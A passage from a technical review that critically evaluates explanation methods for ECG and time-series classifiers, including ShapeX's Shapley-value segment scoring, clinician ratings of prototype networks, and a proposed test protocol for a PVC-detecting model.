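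The best replacement for an occasional abnormal beat is often a normal beat from the same patient, which keeps body build and electrode placement the same. A generative model could also fill the gap from the surrounding signal, but it might restore the abnormality if the rest of the recording makes it predictable.

Replacing a longer segment tends to cause a larger drop, whatever the segment contains. A drop is therefore informative only when compared with the drop from replacing other segments of the same length.

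### ShapeX: scoring segments by replacing them

*SHAPEX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses replacement to explain already trained classifiers of any kind, including those that don't use shapelets. ShapeX learns its own shapelets and uses them only to decide where to cut the series.

The method trains the shapelets to predict the class labels, to lie close to their best-matching segments and to differ from each other. The printed formula for this last aim penalises pairs that are too *dissimilar*, presumably by mistake. Given a new series, the method slides each shapelet along it as a convolution filter. At each time step, a softmax gives each shapelet a share of the activation, and the shares sum to 1. A shapelet's segment consists of the steps where its share exceeds a threshold.

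The importance of a segment is its *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Let $f(G)$ be the classifier's output when only the segments in the set $G$ keep their original values and straight lines replace the rest. With $N$ segments, the value of segment $n$ is

$$\phi_n=\sum_{G\not\ni n}\frac{|G|!\,(N-|G|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[f(G\cup\{n\})-f(G)\big],$$

which is the average effect of restoring segment $n$ when the program restores all segments in a random order.

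Shapley values help with repeated beats. Suppose the classifier gives a probability of 0.1 when the input contains neither of two abnormal beats, and 0.9 when it contains one or both. Deleting one beat leaves the probability at 0.9. The beat's Shapley value is the average of the increase when it is restored first (0.8) and when it is restored second (0), so each beat scores 0.4.

The number of sets doubles with each additional segment. To reduce computation, ShapeX uses only segments connected in time with the one it is scoring, so it could miss this kind of redundancy between beats that are far apart. Its final scores also use the absolute value of $\phi_n$, so a segment that counts *against* the predicted class is highlighted in the same way as one that counts for it.

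Huang and colleagues tested ShapeX on four artificial datasets in which the label depends on either the type of an inserted pattern or the number of copies. The pattern is taller than its surroundings in only two of the datasets. This is a good design because a method that just highlights unusual peaks can do well only on those two. They also used about 92,500 ECG segments with annotated QRS complexes (the main spikes of the heartbeats).

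The table shows how well the importance scores for a transformer agree with the annotated steps, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. The area is 1 if every annotated step ranks above every unannotated step. The last column gives the best result among seven competing methods.

| Dataset | ShapeX | ShapeX, shapelet activations only | ShapeX with ShapeFormer's shapelets | Best competitor |
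|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patterns, normal height | 0.641 | 0.610 | 0.183 | 0.476 |
| Number of patterns, taller | 0.811 | 0.703 | 0.252 | 0.639 |
| ECG | 0.723 | 0.698 | 0.472 | 0.660 |

ShapeX clearly finds the annotated patterns better than its competitors do, but the results in the shapelet activations column undermine this as evidence about the classifier. That column reports a variant in which Huang and colleagues skip the replacement step and use the activations directly as importance scores. As they describe it, the variant never runs the transformer it is supposed to explain, yet it still beats the best competitor on all three datasets. Agreement with the annotations therefore shows mainly that the shapelets match patterns related to the labels.

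The results for other classifiers suggest the same conclusion. On the ECGs, ShapeX scored 0.723 for the transformer, 0.720 for a convolutional network and 0.721 for a recurrent one. Huang and colleagues see this stability as a sign that their method preserves "true causal relationships". But the scores would also be stable if the explanation depended mostly on the shapelets, which are fitted to the labels rather than to the classifier's outputs. If the three classifiers relied on different features, a faithful explanation should change from one to the next.

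The ECG annotations are also a problem. The classifier has to detect atrial fibrillation, which cardiologists recognise from irregular timing and missing P-waves. If a network correctly relied on the stretch before each QRS complex, a faithful explanation of it would score badly against these annotations.

Huang and colleagues got poor results with ShapeFormer's shapelets and concluded that a method must learn shapelets specifically for explanation. That may be true for the way ShapeX divides a series. However, the comparison doesn't show whether ShapeFormer itself relies on its shapelets, because the classifier tested was a different transformer.

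The occlusion test gives better evidence because it depends on the classifier's response. It replaces a growing share of the time steps, starting with those that have the lowest importance scores, and measures how well the classifier still separates the classes. Across 112 UCR datasets, the classifier's performance was highest on average and fell most gradually when ShapeX's scores were used, although no method was best on every dataset. The segments ShapeX highlights thus retain much of the information the classifier needs.

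Part of this advantage may come from ShapeX's use of whole segments. A method that scores single steps leaves scattered fragments after occlusion, which the classifier may classify poorly because they don't resemble its training data. Replacing the same number of steps, in blocks of the same lengths, for every method would separate this effect from the rest of the advantage.

### Does the causal claim follow?

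Huang and colleagues also prove that the Shapley value of a segment equals its *conditional average treatment effect*, a standard quantity in causal inference. In medicine, this would be the average effect of a drug among patients of a certain kind. Here the treatment is keeping a segment instead of replacing it, and the outcome is the classifier's output.

The proof is short because the two quantities have practically the same definition. Both are the average of $f(G\cup\{n\})-f(G)$ over the sets $G$. The claim is correct in a limited sense, since replacing part of an input and rerunning the program is an experiment on that program, but every deletion test is causal in this sense.

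The result doesn't imply that the segment caused the label in the real world. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this when they define the effect in terms of the model's prediction, but they later describe ShapeX as identifying "truly causal segments". Their example uses bone outlines from X-rays, where the highlighted steps 40 to 60 correspond to the growth plate that doctors use to judge maturity. This agreement with medical knowledge is some evidence that the shapelets are sensible, but the picture might look much the same even if the classifier used another part of the outline.

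The test measures a segment's effect relative to a straight line. As the method is written, it also replaces the background between segments with straight lines, so in some runs the classifier's input is a single heartbeat on an otherwise featureless trace. The effect is real, but it describes the classifier's behaviour on inputs that no patient produces.

One of the stated assumptions, that a segment's effect doesn't depend on whether the others are present, is also false in general. In the example with two beats, the effect of one beat is either 0.8 or 0, depending on whether the other is present. The Shapley formula doesn't need this assumption, because it averages over the different cases. A reader who accepted the assumption would expect the effects of separate deletions to add up, and they often don't.

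### What expert ratings measure

For ProtoECGNet, a board-certified cardiologist and a board-certified internist rated every projected prototype on a scale from 1 to 5. They judged whether it was typical of its diagnosis ("representativeness") and whether the signal was clean enough to interpret ("clarity"). The average scores in the preprint by Sethi and colleagues were:

| Reviewer | Representativeness | Clarity |
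|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | 4.29 | 4.48 |
| Internist | 3.59 | 4.73 |

The 95% confidence intervals extend at most 0.07 on either side, but they measure how one reviewer's ratings vary between prototypes. The two reviewers differ by 0.70 on representativeness. With only two reviewers, it is hard to say how a typical doctor would rate the prototypes.

Sethi and colleagues excluded ECGs that the reviewers identified as mislabeled. This is understandable if the aim is to judge typical prototypes. But the network still compares patients' ECGs with the excluded ones, and a review should count mislabeled prototypes as faults.

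The reviewers saw no test recordings or predictions, so their ratings would stay the same if someone shuffled all the weights in the final layer or set them to zero. Good ratings were also likely from the start, as with ProSeNet's annotated heartbeats. The review included no comparison with randomly chosen training recordings that have the same label. Sethi and colleagues call the review an initial validation and write that it doesn't assess downstream utility.

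Song and colleagues ran a more informative study, comparing ProtoSSL with a network trained from scratch with labels using ProtoECGNet's method. Seven final-year medical students, who didn't know which model was which, looked at 20 test ECGs with four diagnoses. They judged whether each prototype was a good example of its diagnosis and whether it convincingly matched the test ECG.

| | ProtoSSL, unchanged after pretraining | Trained from scratch with labels |
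|---|---|---|
| Good example of the diagnosis | 91.4% | 66.4% |
| Convincing match | 82.9% | 67.9% |
| AUROC on PTB-XL | 0.881 | 0.900 |

Both differences in the ratings have a p-value of 0.0156, the smallest possible in this test with seven people ($2/2^7$), so all seven must have favoured ProtoSSL on both questions. However, the ratings cover only 20 cases and four of the 71 diagnoses.

The less accurate network had the more convincing prototypes, so ratings and accuracy can move in opposite directions. The question about matches is a fair test of condition 3, but it doesn't test condition 4, because the students judged how similar two traces looked, not whether the similarity affected the label. Both networks had labelled all 20 cases correctly. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show whether the matches look just as convincing when the label is wrong, which is when a reader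 most needs a warning.

### Matches that change when the picture doesn't

Hoffmann and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does It?*, showed that ProtoPNet's matches can differ greatly from what people see. Carefully constructed noise, too faint for a person to notice, changed which parts of a photograph matched a prototype. Artefacts from ordinary JPEG compression could also make the network's explanations misleading.

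The constructed noise shows the worst case but gives little evidence of how often a match goes wrong in normal use. The compression result is more worrying because image files are routinely compressed. Neither experiment shows that ECG networks are equally fragile, but ECG recordings vary in comparable ways. Hospitals use different amplifiers and filters, and software may round or resample the signal when it exports a file.

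The same test on an ECG would search for the small change that most alters a match. If each measurement could change by at most 0.01 millivolts, the trace would move by at most a tenth of a millimetre on standard ECG paper, where one millivolt is 10 millimetres high. Few readers would notice this. A second run would apply realistic changes instead, such as a slightly different filter, and count how often the displayed prototype changes while the label stays the same.

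### A protocol for one ECG model

Suppose a network with local, projected prototypes detects premature ventricular contractions (PVCs), which are early, unusually wide extra heartbeats. The tester sets all thresholds on validation recordings, then runs the following tests on separate test recordings, including some that the network mislabels.

1. *Is the curve what the model compares with?* Encode the training recording behind each prototype again and compare the result with the stored prototype. The two should be identical apart from rounding. If the display uses a decoder, run the re-encoding check on the drawn curve instead.

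2. *Does the match depend only on the shaded segment?* Replace everything outside the shaded beat and score the match again, as in the receptive-field test described earlier. Divide the change by the gap between the average scores of recordings with and without PVCs. If the typical change is more than, say, a tenth of that gap, the shading is too narrow. For a network like ProtoECGNet, which averages its five best positions, the test has to cover all five.

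3. *Do the two beats look alike?* Show cardiologists 100 test beats, each beside the matched prototype and a PVC from a randomly chosen training patient, without saying which is which. Ask which of the two looks more like the test beat. If they guessed, they would pick the prototype at least 59 times in less than 5% of such studies. The invariance curves described earlier and the search for invisible changes then show which differences the network ignores and which it exaggerates.

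4. *Does the label depend on the match?* Calculate how much of the lead each displayed prototype contributes. Then replace every PVC with one of the patient's normal beats and run the whole network again. As a control, replace the same number of normal beats with other normal beats from the same patient.

Replacing a premature ventricular contraction (PVC) with a new beat at the same early moment changes the beat's shape but not its timing. If the label stays the same, it may depend on the early timing, even though the display suggests that shape was decisive. Moving the new beat to its expected time also removes the timing cue.

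Replacing the beat can't show that the label depended on one particular match, because the same beat may match several prototypes. To test a single match, the tester leaves the recording unchanged and replaces the displayed prototype's similarity score with its average over recordings without PVCs. If replacing the beat removes the label but resetting the score doesn't, the network relies on the beat, but mostly through prototypes that aren't displayed.

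The tests also need checking. The tester can add a small notch after the main spike in half of a set of normal ECGs, and train the same architecture to tell the altered recordings from the others. The notch is the only difference between the classes, so a network that succeeds must rely on it. If the replacement test finds no effect when the tester removes the notch, a negative result for PVCs is little evidence that the network ignores the pattern shown.
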